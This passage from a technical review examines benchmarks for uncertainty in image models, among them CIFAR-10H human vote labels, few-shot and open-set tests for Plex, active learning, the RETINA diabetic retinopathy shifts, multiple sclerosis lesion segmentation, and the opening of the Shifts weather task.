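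This is weak evidence against ensembles of pretrained models, because the ten methods include SWAG and Monte Carlo dropout but not a deep ensemble. The prototype model also reached at most 86.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the large Plex model exceeds 99%. Ray and Srivastava do show that good calibration does not require several networks or repeated random draws, which fits the strong results for temperature scaling on text.

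Calibration is also the task on which an ensemble is easiest to replace. Ensembles are harder to replace at detecting unfamiliar classes. In the ImageNet comparison by Hofman and colleagues, they clearly beat a single ResNet-50, a widely used image network, at this task. The ResNet-50 was competitive at selective prediction, perhaps because many mistakes on familiar classes involve ambiguous pictures, for which a single network already gives low confidence.

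The ensembles in that comparison used more computation than the single network. The comparison also used ImageNet as the task, not as pretraining for another task, so it doesn't show whether ensembles would keep their advantage over a larger pretrained network. The Plex results on Places365 suggest that they might not, since a larger model improved detection five times as much as a deep ensemble did. But Places365 consists of ordinary web photographs, which may resemble some of the billions of web images used in pretraining. Neither study compared a large pretrained network with an ensemble of equal computation on images unlike anything in the pretraining data, where disagreement between members should be most useful.

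## Can suites test ambiguous labels and learning from few examples?

Suites can test both, but ambiguous labels are harder to test because many people must label the same images, and few datasets include such labels. Tests of learning from few examples are easier to build, since researchers can withhold most of the labels in an existing dataset. The Plex suite includes both kinds of test. The pretraining comparison changes on the few-example tests, where models pretrained on ImageNet-21K mostly do better than those pretrained on JFT.

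### Turning votes into probabilities

Most datasets give each image a single label. If a blurred animal is labeled "cat", a model that predicts "cat" with 99% confidence gets almost full credit, even if nearly half the people who look at the picture see a dog. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected the votes needed to detect such overconfidence. They asked 2,571 online workers to each sort 200 images from the CIFAR-10 test set into its ten classes, and discarded the answers of 14 workers who failed too many checks with obvious images. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, has 511,400 judgments of 10,000 images, with 47 to 63 per image and an average of 51. CIFAR-10 was suitable because its images are only 32 pixels wide, whereas people disagree so rarely about sharp photographs that a few dozen votes on each would reveal little.

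The share of votes for each class becomes the target probability. If 30 of 50 people choose "cat" and 20 choose "dog", the target is 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog". Tran and colleagues compare the target $p$ with the model's probabilities $q$ by using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

They average this over all images. A class with no votes adds nothing to the sum, and the result is zero only if the model matches the votes exactly. For the picture that split people 60 to 40, five models might score as follows:

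| Probability of "cat" | Probability of "dog" | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.18 |

The model that slightly prefers "dog" scores better than the one that gives "cat" a probability of 0.90, although an accuracy test would rank them the other way round.

If everyone votes for the same class, the KL divergence is just the log loss on that label. The votes therefore add information only where people disagree, and some of that disagreement is accidental. Suppose 50 of 51 people choose "cat" and one clicks "dog" by mistake. A model that gives "cat" 99% has a KL divergence of 0.004, while one that gives it 99.99% has 0.084. In a dataset of mostly easy images, stray clicks could make up a noticeable part of a very confident model's score.

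### Why ordinary training misses the votes

A dataset's official label is usually the one that most people, or the dataset's creators, agreed on. A model that learned this rule perfectly would give our 60–40 picture a 100% probability of being a cat. It would be perfectly calibrated against the official labels, but its KL divergence from the votes would be infinite. Calibrating well and matching human disagreement can therefore conflict.

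Peterson and colleagues found some evidence of this conflict. They measured cross-entropy, which is the KL divergence plus a constant that depends only on the votes. PyramidNet, an image network of the time, had a cross-entropy of 0.12 against the official labels but 0.54 against the votes. Further training on single labels lowered cross-entropy against the votes only to 0.51, while training on the vote shares lowered it to 0.28. Cross-entropy against the official labels was slightly worse after training on vote shares, at 0.13 compared with 0.11 for single labels. Single labels drawn at random from the votes worked as well as the full shares, which suggests that much of the harm comes from replacing people's varied answers with a consensus.

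Training on votes also helped under distribution shift. Averaged over eight types of network, it raised accuracy from 49.4% to 51.4% on ImageNet pictures of related but different things, such as zebras in place of horses, and from 83.5% to 84.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The networks became much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right, as selective prediction requires. All the networks date from 2019 or earlier and had no large-scale pretraining, so a modern pretrained model might gain less.

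### A larger test with missing votes

Strong models are hard to compare on CIFAR-10H because the Plex models already exceed 99% accuracy on the original labels. Tran and colleagues therefore built ImageNet ReaL-H, which covers ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They averaged the individual answers from an earlier relabelling project, ImageNet ReaL, in the same way as for CIFAR-10H.

But the earlier project had not collected votes for every image. If a group of models all agreed with the original label, the image never went to human annotators. ReaL-H treats these images as if every annotator had chosen the original label. This is reasonable for a clear picture of a zebra, but riskier for a picture that people would disagree about even though the models agreed, because ReaL-H then penalises a model for justified doubt. It may also favour new models that behave like the older ones.

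Tran and colleagues finetuned their models on ordinary single labels and used the votes only for testing. Models with the noisy-label layer matched the votes more closely than an unchanged model did. Plex, which includes that layer, did best on ReaL-H apart from the deep ensemble, which takes more compute. It did worse on CIFAR-10H, perhaps partly because the layer is meant for datasets with many classes, where more labels are easy to confuse. A suite with only one of these datasets would have given a misleading impression of Plex.

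### Human disagreement and ensemble disagreement

Hofman and colleagues ran further tests in 2026 on data with a known or estimated distribution of labels for each image. They used three datasets: microscope pictures of mouse bone with about 15 annotations each, magnetic resonance images of varying quality, and synthetic pictures of coloured circles and ellipses. Some of the synthetic shapes were designed to fall between two colours or between a circle and an ellipse. For each dataset, they built ensembles of ten networks from a pretrained ResNet-50.

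They measured the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For the 60–40 picture, a model that gives "cat" 0.90 is 0.30 away from the votes. The averaged predictions from credal ensembling were 0.22 away on mouse bone, 0.17 on the magnetic resonance images and 0.20 on the synthetic pictures, so these ensembles put roughly a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. The distance also varied widely between images.

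The researchers also checked whether the true probabilities fell within the range of the ten members' predictions. They did for 3.6% of the mouse-bone images, 27% of the magnetic resonance images and 31% of the synthetic pictures. Another method reached 83% on the magnetic resonance images, but only with very wide ranges, which averaged 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. It reached 8% on the synthetic pictures.

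The mouse-bone figure may look worse than it is. When all annotators agree on an image, the target probabilities are 0 and 1, and the ensemble members' range has to come within 0.005 of them. Still, the results fit the distinction between data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty, since ten networks trained on the same data can all misjudge an ambiguous image in the same direction. Disagreement among ensemble members is therefore a poor substitute for disagreement among annotators.

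The vote data also show a weakness in conformal prediction, a technique that returns a set of possible labels instead of one. The user chooses how often the set should contain the right label, here 90%. On the synthetic pictures, one standard version averaged 89.7%, but only 61% of the pictures had a set that covered at least 90% of the label probability. On the mouse bone images, the figures were 90.0% and 74%. The average was close to the target because sets that covered more than necessary made up for those that covered too little. Without a label distribution for each image, researchers can only detect this problem indirectly.

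### Learning from a few examples

The few-shot tests in Plex give the model 1, 5, 10 or 25 labelled examples of each class from CIFAR-100, ImageNet and the seven small image datasets. Tran and colleagues keep the pretrained network fixed, use it to turn each image into a feature vector, and train a simple logistic regression classifier on those vectors. Researchers often use linear regression for this step, but logistic regression produces probabilities, so it also allows tests of uncertainty.

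The pretraining method changed accuracy by only 1 to 2 percentage points on average across the nine datasets. Model size and pretraining data had larger effects. Models pretrained on ImageNet-21K beat those pretrained on JFT in accuracy and most measures of uncertainty. Tran and colleagues describe ImageNet-21K as ten times smaller than JFT, but they think it is closer to the test datasets on average. However, the JFT models were better after finetuning on all of ImageNet, so the best pretraining data may depend on how many labels the user has.

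By contrast, calibration hardly differed between pretraining methods, and the size of the pretraining collection had no significant effect on it, although JFT had clearly improved calibration after full finetuning. Selective prediction was also similar across models. But BatchEnsemble noticeably improved open-set recognition, and ImageNet-21K was again better than JFT. The open-set results come from only two pairs of datasets, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 and ImageNet against Places365.

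The simple classifier may explain why calibration changed so little. The large model produces 1,024 features for each image, and ten examples of each CIFAR-100 class make only 1,000 images, so a linear classifier can usually fit every training label. It then tends to make confident predictions, whichever network supplied the features. Tran and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they describe few-shot calibration as an unsolved problem. The test also replaces each model's own final layer, so it compares pretrained features and can't show whether a layer designed for uncertainty would help.

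In a separate test on ImageNet with five or more examples per class, training all the weights gave 2 to 3 points more accuracy than keeping the network fixed and fitting logistic regression on its features. With one example per class, logistic regression was more accurate, probably because full training overfitted. The test measured only accuracy, so it is unclear which approach gives more reliable confidence.

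### Detecting new classes without finetuning

Pretrained features can also reveal new classes before any finetuning. Tran and colleagues call this zero-shot open-set recognition. They use the same Mahalanobis distance as for finetuned models, but take the feature vectors $z_i$ from the pretrained network. With $N_k$ training images in class $k$ and $N$ in total, the class averages and the shared covariance matrix are:

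$$\mu_k=\frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}z_i,\qquad \Sigma=\frac{1}{N}\sum_k\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}(z_i-\mu_k)(z_i-\mu_k)^{\top}.$$

$\Sigma$ reduces the weight of differences from a class average in directions where images of the same class vary a lot. The name "zero-shot" is a little misleading, because although the method avoids training, computing the class averages requires labelled images.

Pretrained features also describe many things that have nothing to do with the classes, such as the background, and these can distort the distance. The relative Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. It fits one more average $\mu_0$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_0$ to all the training images together, ignoring their classes, and subtracts the distance to that overall average:

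$$\mathrm{RMD}(z)=\min_k\,(z-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k)-(z-\mu_0)^{\top}\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0).$$

Suppose there are only two features. The first separates two equally common classes, averaging −3 in one and 3 in the other. The second records brightness and averages 0 in both classes. Within each class, the features are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. Across all images, brightness still has a variance of 1, but the first feature has a variance of 10 because its class averages are far apart.

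A very bright image of a known class might have the features (3, 4), which give it a plain distance of 0 + 16 = 16. An image of a new class might fall between the two known classes, at (0, 0), with a plain distance of 9. The plain distance therefore wrongly ranks the bright image as less familiar. The correction subtracts 9/10 + 16 = 16.9 from the bright image's distance, leaving −0.9. It subtracts nothing from the other image's distance, which stays at 9, so the image of the new class now ranks as less familiar.

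The correction has a cost. If a new class differed from the known ones only in brightness, the relative distance would miss it.

The table compares both distances without finetuning to the ordinary score after finetuning. All figures are AUROCs for the large Plex model pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

| Known classes against new classes | Plain distance, no finetuning | Relative distance, no finetuning | Highest class probability, finetuned |
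|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 0.902 | 0.915 | 0.934 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.864 | 0.919 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-100 against house numbers | 0.956 | 0.932 | 0.932 |
| CIFAR-10 against house numbers | 0.895 | 0.957 | 0.996 |

Tran and colleagues cite the 0.915 and 0.934 in the first row as a sign that the pretrained model comes close to the finetuned one, but the two figures use different scores. With the relative distance, the finetuned model reaches 0.959, so finetuning roughly halves the share of pairs the score puts in the wrong order. The gap is also much wider when CIFAR-10 supplies the known classes. However, the pretrained model's plain distance separated CIFAR-100 from house numbers better than the finetuned model's class probabilities did.

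After finetuning, the plain distance scores 0.975 on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, better than the relative distance. Finetuning may already have reduced the influence of irrelevant features, which would leave less for the relative distance to correct. Someone who chose a detector based only on pretrained features might therefore choose the wrong one for the finetuned model.

### Choosing which images to label

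Active learning tests whether a model's uncertainty can reduce the amount of labelling people have to do. Researchers start with a small labelled set, finetune the model, and use its predictions to choose the next images for people to label. They repeat the finetuning and selection until the labelling budget runs out.

Tran and colleagues chose images by margin sampling, which takes those with the smallest gap between the two highest class probabilities. If a model gives the top two classes for one image 0.50 and 0.45, the margin is 0.05. If it gives one class 0.40 and six others 0.10 each for a second image, the margin is 0.30. Margin sampling picks the first image because its label would decide between two classes that the model rates as almost equally likely, even though the model's top probability is lower for the second image.

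The table shows how many fewer labels margin sampling needed to match the best accuracy from randomly chosen images, using Plex models pretrained on JFT:

| Dataset | Labels at the start | Maximum labels | Reduction in labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 200 | 37.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 2,000 | 31.6% |
| ImageNet | 2,000 | 20,000 | 35.9% |
| Places365 | 730 | 7,300 | 10.3% |

On ImageNet, this means about 7,000 fewer images to label. With ImageNet-21K pretraining, the saving was only about 20%, yet those models were more accurate than the JFT models on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Each percentage is relative to the same model using random selection, so a larger saving doesn't mean the model is better.

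Without pretraining, margin sampling was no better than random selection. A network that is wrong about most images can't be used to identify the ones near the boundary between two classes. On CIFAR-10, the network without pretraining started at about 20% accuracy and needed roughly 200 labels to reach 30%, while the pretrained models started at 50–60% and gained ten points from about ten labels.

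The results of Hofman and colleagues suggest that pretraining is not the only way to get past this stage. They trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 from scratch, starting with 1,000 labels and adding 1,000 in each of nine rounds. Margin sampling raised the average accuracy over the process from 79.4% to 81.5%. Their first round used five times as many labels as the entire Plex experiment, which probably made the network's uncertainty informative enough to help.

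Deep ensembles did best in this test, with an average accuracy of 84.3%. Hofman and colleagues attribute the ensembles' lead mainly to better predictions, because ensembles trained on randomly chosen images already matched a single network with margin sampling. Two single-network methods, which change how the network represents or separates the classes, reached 82.4%. None of these networks was pretrained, so the size of the ensembles' advantage may differ for a pretrained model like Plex.

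In the experiments, choosing which examples to label by knowledge uncertainty worked no better than choosing by total uncertainty. In theory it should work best, because new labels can't remove data uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, deep ensembles did equally well with either measure. On a synthetic dataset of numerical measurements, average accuracy was 85.7% with total uncertainty and 78.3% with knowledge uncertainty. A single network that learned from randomly chosen examples did better than both, at 87.5%. Hofman and colleagues suggest that data uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where extra labels are useful. They also note that the estimates of knowledge uncertainty may be too poor to test the theory fairly.

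Better calibration did not reliably help either. Adding temperature scaling to margin sampling lowered average accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.5% to 80.0%, close to that of random selection. It also lowered accuracy on both numerical datasets tested. The temperature has to be fitted on held-out labels, which may have left fewer for training.

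## Do the gains carry over to medical images from other hospitals and countries?

The gains carry over only in part. On eye scans from India, the pretrained Plex models gave better probabilities than networks trained from scratch, but they were no more accurate than the best ensemble of those networks and were worse at abstaining. On brain scans from a new hospital, ensembles greatly improved the uncertainty estimates, but the predictions were still much worse than at the hospitals that supplied the training data.

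### Two shifts in one eye disease

Band and colleagues' RETINA benchmark consists of two tests built from the diabetic retinopathy scans. In the country-shift test, networks train on American scans and then diagnose Indian ones. In the severity-shift test, they train only on American eyes of grades 0 to 2 and then diagnose eyes of grades 3 and 4. Both tests ask networks to classify eyes as diseased (grade 2 or higher) or healthy (grade 0 or 1). Severity shift could arise in practice because severe disease is rare, so a training set may contain few examples. Some signs of severe disease, such as bleeding into the gel inside the eye, don't appear in milder cases.

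The appendix to the Plex paper puts the severity cut-off one grade lower than Band and colleagues do. It describes training on eyes with no worse than mild disease and testing on those with moderate or worse disease. That can't be right, because grades 0 and 1 share a label, so the classifier would see only one label in training. A figure caption in the same appendix gives the same cut-off as Band and colleagues.

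Tran and colleagues also group severity shift with tests of unfamiliar classes. But a severely diseased eye still has a correct label in this task, unlike a coyote shown to a classifier of dog breeds, so a network should confidently label it diseased.

Band and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch with one ordinary method and five Bayesian ones. They also built three-member ensembles for all six methods, because earlier papers had often compared ensembles of one method with single networks of another. They tried at least 32 settings for each method and repeated the chosen setting with six random seeds.

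### The ranking changed in India

The table shows diagnostic AUROC, which measures how well a model separates diseased eyes from healthy ones. "Most certain 30%" means the scans left after the other 70% go to an expert.

| Method | US, all scans | US, most certain 30% | India, all scans | India, most certain 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0.874 | 0.949 | 0.922 | 0.554 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.903 | 0.950 | 0.942 | 0.674 |
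| Monte Carlo dropout ensemble | 0.925 | 0.977 | 0.941 | 0.623 |
| Rank-1 ensemble | 0.895 | 0.916 | 0.941 | 0.924 |
| Mean-field ensemble | 0.854 | 0.892 | 0.932 | 0.942 |

The last two methods are forms of variational inference. The mean-field version treats the weights as independent, and the rank-1 version is the Bayesian counterpart of BatchEnsemble.

On American scans, dropout performed best both with and without abstention. Even a single dropout network, at 0.914, beat the deep ensemble. The minimum standard for automated diagnosis set by Britain's National Health Service is to catch 85% of diseased eyes and clear 80% of healthy ones. Only the dropout methods met it on American scans, but nearly every method met it on Indian scans. A hospital that checked only these figures could conclude that the networks still worked well on the Indian scans.

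The problem became clear when the models abstained on the scans they were least certain about. Among the 30% of Indian scans on which the ordinary network was most certain, its AUROC was close to chance, and the dropout ensemble did little better. The mean-field ensemble did best, although it was one of the weakest methods on American scans.

This did not show up in the calibration error. On Indian scans, a single mean-field network and the ordinary network both had an expected calibration error of 0.13. But on the 30% of scans each network was most certain about, the mean-field network had an AUROC of 0.930 and the ordinary network had 0.554.

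### Why rejecting more scans did not help

Rejecting uncertain scans raises accuracy only if the rejected scans contain a larger share of mistakes than the ones that remain. The accuracies that Band and colleagues report at three rejection rates are enough to work out how often each network was right at different levels of certainty:

| Model and test scans | Least certain 50% | Next 20% | Most certain 30% |
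|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, US | 81.3% | 95.0% | 96.5% |
| Ordinary network, India | 84.8% | 90.9% | 85.4% |
| Dropout ensemble, US | 85.4% | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| Dropout ensemble, India | 87.2% | 88.5% | 87.7% |
| Deep ensemble, India | 82.6% | 95.9% | 90.1% |
| Mean-field ensemble, India | 80.3% | 93.3% | 94.0% |

Accuracy rises with certainty on American scans, but on Indian scans the ordinary network was right less often on the 30% it was most certain about than on the next 20%. Raising the rejection rate from 50% to 70% therefore discards the more accurate group, and accuracy on the remaining scans falls from 87.6% to 85.4%. The dropout ensemble was about equally accurate on Indian scans at every level of certainty, so its confidence was almost no help in identifying wrong diagnoses.

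Suppose a clinic tests the ordinary network on American scans and decides to send the least certain half to an expert. It would expect errors in 4.1% of the automatic diagnoses, but in India it would get 12.4%. If the expert were perfect, the combined accuracy in India would be 93.8%. Sending a random half to the expert would already give 93.1%, so nearly all the benefit would come from the expert's time rather than the choice of scans.

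Many of the ordinary network's confident mistakes on Indian scans were probably healthy eyes that it called diseased. Band and colleagues report the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when most eyes with a high predicted probability of disease really are diseased. For this network, it averaged 0.923 over all rejection rates. The AUROC was near chance on the most certain scans, so an average that high is hard to reach unless most of those eyes were diseased. In such a group, even random guesses have high precision. Calling a healthy eye diseased causes an unnecessary appointment, which is less harmful than missing disease, but no expert would have checked these mistakes before the patient heard the result.

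The Indian collection also has a different mix of grades. Band and colleagues tested whether this explained the failure by resampling the Indian scans to match the American proportions. Diagnostic AUROC rose further, and abstention worked slightly better but was still much worse than on American scans at high rejection rates. They suggest equipment or patient demographics as possible causes. Graders in the two countries may also have used different cutoffs between grades, which resampling would not reveal.

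### Uncertainty did not pick out the Indian scans

Band and colleagues tested whether networks are more uncertain about scans from unfamiliar equipment, as a clinic might hope. They used the entropy of each prediction to separate Indian scans from American ones. The deep ensemble's AUROC was 0.417, worse than guessing, so it tended to be less uncertain about the Indian scans. The ordinary network scored 0.376, and the best method, the mean-field ensemble, reached only 0.524.

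If the clinic kept an uncertainty threshold chosen on American scans, it would probably send a smaller share of Indian scans to experts. Yet the deep ensemble got 12.5% of the Indian scans wrong, compared with 9.7% of the American ones.

A low score on this test isn't always a fault, as the severity-shift results show:

| Ensemble | AUROC for detecting severe eyes as unfamiliar | Accuracy on severe eyes | Accuracy after rejecting half |
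|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.383 | 87.4% | 99.4% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.568 | 74.5% | 89.8% |
| Radial variational | 0.797 | 54.4% | 58.0% |

The radial ensemble, another form of variational inference, was the best at flagging eyes with severe disease as unfamiliar but the worst at diagnosing them, missing nearly half of the severe cases. The dropout ensemble had low uncertainty on many of these eyes because it recognised the disease. A hospital that chose a model by its ability to detect unfamiliar scans would have picked the radial ensemble.

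Accuracy on severe eyes can't be compared with accuracy on milder ones. All the severe eyes are diseased, so accuracy there is the share that the network catches. In the milder test set, about 85% of the eyes are healthy, so a network could reach about that accuracy by labelling every eye healthy. The ordinary network's fall from 87.9% on milder eyes to 74.4% on severe ones therefore doesn't mean that severe disease is harder to recognise. Its diagnostic AUROC rose from 0.820 to 0.863 when Band and colleagues added the severe eyes to the milder test set.

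The misses still matter for safety. The ordinary network and the single mean-field and rank-1 networks gave low uncertainty to many severe eyes that they wrongly called healthy, so an expert would never see those scans. For the other eyes, accuracy rose steadily as the networks rejected more, as intended. A single dropout network reached 100% accuracy after rejecting roughly half of the severe eyes, while the ordinary network had to reject nearly 20 percentage points more.

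### Tuning can matter as much as the method

The rankings above come from networks whose settings Band and colleagues chose using American scans alone. They then repeated the choice with the help of 733 Indian scans. The networks did not train on these scans, which served only for comparing candidate settings. The table gives the area under the accuracy-rejection curve on the Indian test scans:

| Ensemble | Settings chosen on US scans | Settings chosen on US and Indian scans |
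|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 91.0% | 90.7% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Mean-field | 92.4% | 93.7% |
| Function-space variational | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| Radial variational | 80.8% | 94.6% |

The radial ensemble went from last place to first, while the deep ensemble did not improve at all. (The function-space method defines its distributions over the network's outputs rather than its weights.)

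The Indian scans may not account for all of the improvement, because Band and colleagues also changed how they picked settings, from the best diagnostic AUROC in the first round to the best accuracy under abstention in the second. The radial ensemble's accuracy on American scans also rose, from 74.2% to 87.2%, so its first settings were probably poor for accuracy. Either way, a few hundred graded local scans could be useful to a clinic that has too few to train its own network.

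Image preparation also affected the results. All the scans went through a smoothing step taken from the winning entry in an earlier competition. With a slightly weaker version of that step, the deep ensemble's AUROC on its most certain 30% of Indian scans rose from 0.674 to 0.822, a larger gain than the ensemble had over a single network.

In the severity test, the weakest smoothing raised a dropout network's accuracy on severe eyes from 86.4% to 93.5% but lowered it on milder eyes from 90.5% to 76.1%. The network may have classified more eyes as diseased, which always helps accuracy on a test set without healthy eyes.

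### What pretraining added

Tran and colleagues finetuned their large image models on the same American scans and compared them with the best results from RETINA. The table adds a second ensemble from RETINA that they did not include:

| Model | US accuracy | US log loss | India accuracy | India log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout ensemble, from scratch | 91.6% | 0.25 | 87.6% | 0.92 |
| Function-space ensemble, from scratch | 90.6% | 0.28 | 88.9% | 0.58 |
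| Unmodified model, pretrained on JFT | 88.7% | 0.30 | 85.5% | 0.49 |
| Plex, pretrained on JFT | 90.0% | 0.28 | 88.8% | 0.45 |
| Plex, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 89.8% | 0.28 | 88.4% | 0.44 |

On American scans, the dropout ensemble did best even though its networks were never trained on web photographs. Tran and colleagues suggest this is because retinal scans differ from web images. The task also has plenty of labelled scans, so it needs pretraining less than a task with only a few hundred.

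On the 2,929 Indian scans, Plex was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the dropout ensemble, a difference of about 35 scans. Tran and colleagues compared Plex with this ensemble, which had done best in the United States. But the function-space ensemble was as accurate as Plex in India, so these results don't show that pretraining improved accuracy there.

Plex's advantage in log loss is more convincing, because its 0.45 is also lower than the function-space ensemble's 0.58. This suggests that Plex made fewer extremely confident mistakes. The unmodified pretrained model also had a much lower log loss in India than the ordinary network from RETINA (0.49 against 2.68), although it was slightly less accurate (85.5% against 86.2%). Pretraining may not be the only cause, because the pretrained models are also much larger and have a different design.

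A hospital with some Indian scans for tuning might not need Plex for this either. When Band and colleagues used such scans to choose the function-space ensemble's settings, it reached 89.7% accuracy and a log loss of 0.42. Plex was not tuned on Indian scans, so local tuning could improve its results too.

Plex gave better probabilities but was no better at abstaining. On Indian scans, the version pretrained on ImageNet-21K had an area under the accuracy-rejection curve of 90.4%, compared with 89.5% for the unmodified model and 91.2% for a model with only the noisy-label layer. The rank-1 ensemble from RETINA, whose settings were chosen using only American scans, reached 92.8%. As with the networks trained from scratch, rejecting more Indian scans eventually lowered the pretrained models' accuracy.

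Plex abstained poorly when the scans came from another country, but it did well under severity shift, where the disease was worse than in training. Its area there was 96.9%, against 94.4% for the unmodified model, and its accuracy rose steadily as it rejected more scans. The dropout ensemble from RETINA did about as well, at 97.3%.

### Brain scans from a hidden hospital

*Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022) added a harder kind of medical task to the Shifts benchmark. Multiple sclerosis leaves lesions in the brain that doctors track with MRI scans. The model must outline these lesions by deciding whether each voxel, a tiny cube of the three-dimensional scan, belongs to one.

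The training set contains only 33 scans, from Rennes, Bordeaux and Lyon in France and Best in the Netherlands. Another 33 scans from the same places test the model under familiar conditions. The shifted test uses 74 private scans from Lausanne in Switzerland. Researchers submit their models to a public leaderboard, which runs them on these scans, so no one can tune a model on that data directly. Another 25 scans, from Ljubljana in Slovenia, are public and used for development.

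The sites differ in scanners, image resolution and annotation guidelines. Seven experts marked the lesions in the French scans, but only two marked those in the scans from Best and Lausanne. Some of a model's apparent errors in Lausanne may therefore reflect a different way of outlining lesions.

The usual measure of overlap between a model's outline and the experts' is the Dice score:

$$\mathrm{Dice}=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

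where $TP$ is the number of lesion voxels that the model finds, $FP$ the number of healthy voxels that it marks by mistake, and $FN$ the number of lesion voxels that it misses. The score favours patients with more disease. If a model finds every lesion voxel but also marks 50 healthy ones, it scores 0.98 for a patient with 1,000 lesion voxels and 0.80 for one with 100. Malinin and colleagues therefore use a normalised version that removes the link with the total volume of lesions.

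They also plot a retention curve over voxels. The retention area in the table is the area between that curve and a perfect score, so lower is better. U-Net is a convolutional network common in medical imaging, and UNETR replaces part of it with a transformer.

| Model | Dice, training hospitals | Dice, Lausanne | Retention area, training hospitals | Retention area, Lausanne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
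| U-Net | 67.6% | 55.8% | 2.77% | 9.87% |
| U-Net, ensemble of five | 68.9% | 57.5% | 1.76% | 7.40% |
| U-Net trained with dropout | 63.9% | 54.4% | 2.66% | 9.71% |
| The same, five dropout runs | 61.8% | 50.1% | 2.52% | 7.89% |
| UNETR | 69.3% | 56.8% | 1.95% | 6.47% |
| UNETR, ensemble of five | 71.4% | 59.5% | 0.63% | 2.88% |

Every model's Dice score fell by 9 to 13 points in Lausanne, and the two standard designs lost about 19 points each in Ljubljana. The transformer scored about 2 points higher than U-Net on familiar scans but lost just as much when the hospital changed, so its better design did not make it more robust. A single UNETR kept only a 1-point lead in Lausanne.

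Ensembles raised the Dice score in Lausanne by 1.7 points for U-Net and 2.7 for UNETR, recovering only a small part of the loss. They improved the uncertainty estimates much more. The UNETR ensemble cut the retention area in Lausanne by more than half, from 6.47% to 2.88%. Since its outlines were only slightly better, most of that improvement must come from assigning higher uncertainty to the voxels it got wrong.

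Part of this gain may come from the uncertainty measure, because the single models used entropy while the ensembles used a measure of disagreement between their members. A single network cannot provide the second measure, so being able to use it is still an advantage of ensembles.

Averaging five dropout runs made the outlines worse in Lausanne, lowering Dice from 54.4% to 50.1%, but improved the retention area from 9.71% to 7.89%. Someone who looked only at Dice would reject the averaged version, even though its uncertainty would better guide a reviewer to the errors.

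That benefit depends on a reviewer correcting the most uncertain voxels one by one, which no radiologist would do. Malinin and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how best to show doctors the uncertainty of individual voxels without distracting them. They would like uncertainty estimates for whole lesions and patients, and they note that even a clinical trial would need an agreed way to judge whether the estimates had helped.

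### Tests of newer medical models

RETINA and the multiple-sclerosis task date from 2022 or earlier, and tests from 2025 and 2026 have mixed results on whether newer models are more reliable. The strongest evidence for progress is that Roschewitz and colleagues found finetuned foundation models to be better calibrated in tests that included medical images. But good calibration did not guarantee useful abstention in RETINA or in the intensive-care models of Lechuga López and colleagues.

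*OpenMIBOOD* (2025) provides benchmarks for the third ability, detecting unfamiliar inputs in medical images. One of its measures is the false-positive rate at the threshold where the true-positive rate is 95%, which is closer to a clinic's decision than AUROC. If unfamiliar scans count as positives, a rate of 40% means that to catch 95% of them, a clinic must also send 40% of its ordinary scans for review.

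The severity results from RETINA are a reason for caution with such benchmarks, because the ensemble that was best at detecting severe cases was also the worst at diagnosing them. A hospital would need to measure detection, accuracy and abstention on the same model, using scans from its own equipment.

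## What do weather, translation, driving and shipping data add?

Most of the tests so far use photographs, sentences or medical scans, and most are classification tasks. In Shifts, which the technology company Yandex and several universities released in 2021, models predict temperatures and the paths of moving cars, and translate text. The data come mainly from Yandex's services, where conditions change in ordinary use.

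Malinin and colleagues trained most of their baseline models from scratch on the data for each task, so Shifts provides tests for pretrained models but few results on them.

### How Shifts is built

Every task has a fixed split into a training set, a development set for tuning and an evaluation set for the final score. The development and evaluation sets each have one part that matches the training data and one that is shifted. The two shifted parts differ, so tuning a model to one particular shift is not enough. In the driving task, for example, researchers can tune models on shifted scenes from Skolkovo, Innopolis and Modiin, but the shifted evaluation scenes come from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor.

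The data include labels for climate, city and weather, but only for analysing results. Models can't use them in training or prediction, because a system in real use has no signal that conditions have changed. WILDS, by contrast, makes such labels available to models.

The main score is the error-retention area over matched and shifted data together. We can separate the effect of the uncertainty estimates from that of accuracy by comparing this area with the area for a random order, which is half the model's average error. If the two are close, the model's uncertainty estimates hardly help to find its errors.

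### Weather: a new climate and a new season

The weather data have 10 million rows from about 8,000 stations, covering September 2018 to September 2019. Each row has 123 inputs, including the output of three physical forecasting models, so the task is largely to correct existing forecasts for a particular place. One version is to predict air temperature, and another is to predict which of nine classes of cloud and precipitation applies.

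The training rows come from tropical, dry and mild climates between September and early April. The shifted evaluation rows come from snowy and polar climates between mid-May and early July. The main baseline uses gradient-boosted trees, a standard method for tables that adds up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Malinin and colleagues also tested FT-Transformer, a neural network for tables.

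The table gives the root-mean-square temperature error in degrees Celsius. The retention areas use squared errors, and the last column is calculated from the overall error.

| Model | Error, matched | Error, shifted | Retention area | Area for a random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One boosted-tree model | 1.60 | 2.60 | 2.32 | 2.33 |
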